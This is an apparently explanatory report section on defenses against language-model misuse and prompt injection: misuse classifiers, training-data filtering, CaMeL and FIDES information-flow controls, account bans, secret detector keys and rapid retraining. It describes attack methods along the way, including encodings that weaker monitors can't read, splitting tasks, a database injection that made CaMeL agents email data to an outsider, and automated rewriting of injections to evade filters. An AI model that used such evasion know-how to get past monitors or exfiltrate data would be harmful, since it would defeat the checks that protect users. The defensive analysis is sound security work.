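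Dual-use questions are harder still, because the same words can come from an honest person or a criminal. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who ask a certain question about growing viruses means harm. Blocking the question stops that person but also turns away the other 9,999, and a better classifier can't separate them if everyone's wording is the same. AISI suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend for this reason. Computer security has many harmless uses, since finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it.

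Third, these defenses push attackers toward formats that the model can interpret but the classifier can't. Classifiers are often smaller than the models they protect because they have to run on so much traffic. AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can use a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't interpret. A probe may narrow this gap because it uses the protected model's processing of the text.

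Like a perplexity filter, all three pressures lead attackers toward conversations that look ordinary, and these may be harder to notice than a role-play jailbreak. But an attacker who evades a perplexity filter by switching from gibberish to role-play can get an equally good answer, whereas splitting a task or disguising a reply usually means more work, a worse answer or both.

### The November 2026 release pause

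Anthropic relies on such classifiers enough to hold back products when the classifiers fall short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed on November 30 that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei cited the pause as an example of the costly delays the company had accepted.

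A classifier that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one, even if it catches the same share of attacks. If the new model's help would let a criminal do ten times as much damage, the share of attacks that get through has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the expected harm the same. The more capable model may also be better at following disguised requests and writing disguised replies, which would make attacks harder to detect as the potential damage grows.

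## Do limits on access, feedback and damage avoid the problem?

A classifier that reads replies still has to recognize harm, so attackers have a reason to disguise it. Some defenses don't depend on recognizing harmful content. Non-executable memory stopped injected code from running, whatever it looked like, and a bank can refuse a spammer's card payments without reading the spam. Similarly, language model developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, limit what a hijacked agent can do, restrict who uses a model, or make it harder for attackers to learn from their failures.

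### Removing the knowledge

A jailbreak can't extract facts that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could keep a model from learning about biological weapons by removing documents from its training data. The researchers measured the model's knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology.

Their filter first searches for documents containing at least two terms from a list. About 92% of documents don't, and these are kept without further checks. A small classifier can then check the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final phase, one version of the filter used both stages and removed 5%, while a stricter version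 used only keywords and removed 9.4%.

The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer separately. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the material left out of their original training, and the models still resisted substantially. But this took only 17 hours on two data-center chips, so a well-funded attacker could retrain them for much longer.

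Attackers can also put the missing facts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it to answer correctly. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defenses held when the model was both retrained and given a passage. An attacker who can find the right passages can also read them without a model, so the model may add little.

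Better-written prompts don't restore facts that were filtered out of the training data. The filter relies on keywords, but jailbreakers don't normally write the training documents, so they can't reword them to get past it. Filtering may also mean worse answers for people such as vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could keep sensitive material in a separate database for trusted users. Filtering offers much less protection against harassment or fraud, which need little specialist knowledge.

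### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Prompt injection requires a different approach because an agent often needs to read untrusted text to do its job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes constraining agents so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger any consequential action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it opens the calendar, the agent can commit to reading today's entries and then sending one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry then can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's text.

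*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops this idea further with a system called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each action. A policy might forbid sending private data to a stranger.

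Untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add new ones. This guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing the injection, so a fluent injection has no advantage over a clumsy one.

Connecting several protected agents can break the guarantee. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a group of three agents, each using CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the database made the group also email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent had pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted.

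The researchers solved this by passing untrusted data between agents separately from instructions. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the new design. The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and one model resisted all of them without any defense, so the design itself is a better reason for confidence than the 0% result.

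On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran 97 harmless tasks with a smaller model and no attacks, and CaMeL completed 49 of them. Some failures were due to poor planning by the model, but security policies blocked at least 17 tasks.

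*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and blocks actions that break its policies. In the paper's test, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and none succeeded against FIDES. But across four groups of harmless tasks, the basic agent completed an average of 84% and FIDES completed 50%. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is supposed to prevent.

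Asking the user to approve blocked actions can let agents complete some of these tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats each approval as a burden and studies agents that ask only when an action fails a policy check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users may approve unsafe actions, so frequent requests would give attackers another way to succeed.

Attackers can still cause harm within the permitted plan. An email could trick the model that reads it into producing an empty or false summary, which Costa and colleagues' main policies don't prevent. Here a believable lie works better than a strange one, although it can do less damage than taking control of the agent.

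### Restricting who can use a model

Companies can reserve a model's riskier abilities for people who prove their identity. OpenAI gives verified security researchers more capable and permissive models through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Applicants have to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individual members also need a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing members until October 1, 2026 to meet these requirements, and those who miss the deadline return to ordinary access.

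A fluent prompt doesn't help anyone pass an ID check. Attackers would instead try to steal or rent a verified account, which is why the program requires security keys. Once inside, they could falsely claim permission to test someone else's computers, and good writing would help them do that. They could also switch to a downloadable model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such models trailed the leading closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. ID checks also take some privacy from honest researchers and may shut out those without the right documents.

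For most users, companies rely on monitoring accounts and banning misused ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and cyberattacks. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026.

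These counts can't show how many attackers escaped notice or came back with new accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that only one case in the September report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards on those models could explain this, but so could fewer users or undetected misuse.

A ban makes each failure more expensive. If monitoring catches an attempt with probability $d$ and the company bans the account immediately, the chance that an account survives $n$ independent attempts is

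$$(1-d)^n.$$

With $d = 5\%$, only 0.6% of accounts would survive 100 attempts. An attack like Best-of-N, which can take 10,000 tries, would use up about 500 accounts, or about 250 if more fluent wording halved $d$. But each account would still have to avoid detection on every attempt, whereas an attacker facing only a filter can fail thousands of times before succeeding.

The chance of being flagged also grows with each prompt for honest users. At one false alarm per 2,000 prompts, the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest classifiers, someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. Banning people after a single alarm would therefore be unacceptable.

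Investigators can review an account's whole history, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide a project by splitting it across conversations. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company also uses public information and tips from partners, which could expose an attacker whose prompts all look innocent. Reviewing account histories requires people to accept more surveillance of their conversations. Banning accounts does little against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim.

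### Hiding what the detector noticed

Attackers improve by trying variations and seeing which ones fail. A company could make this harder by flagging accounts silently and banning them days later. Someone banned after 200 prompts wouldn't know which ones had caused the ban. But attackers can still get harmful replies until they are banned, and an honest user banned by mistake can't tell what went wrong either.

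Attackers can tell whether an attack worked even if the detector doesn't report its decisions. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that rewrites injections with only their success rate as feedback. This feedback is realistic because someone who tries to redirect payments can count the payments that arrive. With one small model as the agent, six rounds of rewriting raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28%.

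Defenders can also vary the detector, so that attackers don't know exactly what to imitate. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection*, tried this on web traffic. Their detector splits each packet into "words" wherever certain characters occur, and compares them with the words in past traffic:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{words not seen before}}{\text{all words in the packet}}.$$

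The secret key is the set of characters that separate words. A site can choose 20 of them from 119 possibilities in about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ ways, and each choice produces a different list of normal words.

Mrdovic and Perunicic disguised four versions of an attack by replacing random characters with words that the original detector treated as normal. The table shows the average scores, where higher scores are more suspicious.

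| Detector | Original attack | Disguised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separators known to the attacker | 77.5 | 50.0 |
| First secret set | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Second secret set | 71.8 | 79.3 |

The disguise made the attack look more suspicious to the detectors with secret keys. But this was a single handmade disguise, and even the detector it targeted would have caught it at a threshold of 20, which flagged at most ten harmless packets a day. Nobody tried to learn the keys by sending test packets. Secret keys therefore make shallow imitation easier to detect, but an attacker could still benefit from copying long stretches of real traffic, which would contain mostly familiar words under any key.

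The paper's title refers to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Only the key needs to be secret, because the user can replace it. Mrdovic and Perunicic's detector can learn a new key's word list in minutes if the site has kept records of normal traffic.

Secrecy can delay attackers, but it's risky to depend on it. A detector reveals a little about itself each time an attack passes or fails, whereas a good cipher reveals nothing useful when an attacker guesses the wrong key. An attacker also needs only one input that passes the detector, not the key. DataSentinel's secret key failed for a simpler reason, which is that an injection could make the model return it. CaMeL follows Kerckhoffs' rule better because its guarantee holds even when attackers have read the design.

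### Retraining after the first attack

Defenders can also accept that new attacks will get through and try to block them quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024) on six kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR, many-shot prompting and ciphers. They took one successful example of each and had a language model write about 1,000 similar attacks, then trained an input classifier on those attacks and harmless prompts.

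Retraining cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, by a factor of more than 15. The average success rate was 1.3% with the generated examples and 12% without them. Another method, which blocked prompts that matched text patterns, also did well on the original kinds of attack but lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered ones than retraining did.

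The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts, but Peng and colleagues measured this on ordinary chats, few of which would have resembled the attacks. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD on malicious pop-ups and tested it on harmless ones, false alarms rose sharply. Peng and colleagues also used altered attacks prepared in advance, so their results don't show what an attacker could do by tuning against the retrained classifier.

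Quick retraining can make developing new attacks less profitable. In the earlier example, the fluent attack cost $5,000 to develop and earned $9 per attempt at site B. An attacker making 100 attempts a day there would need six days to recover the cost. If B retrained its defense and blocked the attack within three days, developing it for B alone would lose money.

Rapid response works only if the defender notices the attack and can tolerate the damage done before the fix, so it suits spam or routine fraud better than weapons. Peng and colleagues caution that it may be inadequate when a single reply can cause great harm.

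### Does looking ordinary help the attacker?

The table applies this test to each kind of defense.

| Defense | Does more ordinary-looking text help? | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | No | Less help with related science |
| Separating instructions from data | Only for harm within the permitted plan | Blocked tasks and approval requests |
| Identity checks | Not to gain access, but possibly afterward | Less privacy, and exclusion of some researchers |
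| Monitoring and bans | Yes, but it has to work on every attempt | Surveillance and mistaken bans |
| Silent or late detection | Yes, though attackers learn more slowly | Harm before the response, and unexplained bans |
| Secret or varied detectors | Close imitation helps, but shallow imitation can backfire | False alarms |
| Rapid retraining | Yes, until the next update | False alarms on similar harmless text |

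Ma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they ran the same rewriting attacker against text filters and against defenses that limit what an agent can do. Rewriting defeated PIGuard and raised the attack's success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. The researchers argue that rewording can't defeat CaMeL or ROPE, a similar defense, as long as the policies are correct. Four of them helped develop ROPE, but the argument follows from how both defenses work.

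DRIFT falls between the two groups because it restricts an agent's actions but also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Rewriting the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%, which suggests that fluent attacks can exploit any part of a defense that judges text.

CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced completed tasks the most on four of the five models. The text filters PIGuard and Protect AI cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half. ROPE and Progent, which restricts the tools an agent can use, lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points.

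CaMeL looks less attractive in a small test from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), where agents completed only 27.5% of their tasks with it, compared with 90% with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against CaMeL and 7.5% against PromptArmor. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, so this difference may amount to only two attacks out of 40. The attacks also weren't tuned to each defense, unlike those of Ma and colleagues.

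Ordinary-looking text helps attackers most when the user gives the agent a vague task. Ma and colleagues' attacks on PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user told the agent to follow instructions in outside text, such as an online to-do list. Such a task requires the agent to act on instructions it finds in the text, so an injection can pass as another item on the list. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11% even on these tasks. But on many of these tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed the agent only to read, which would also stop it from carrying out the tasks on a legitimate list.
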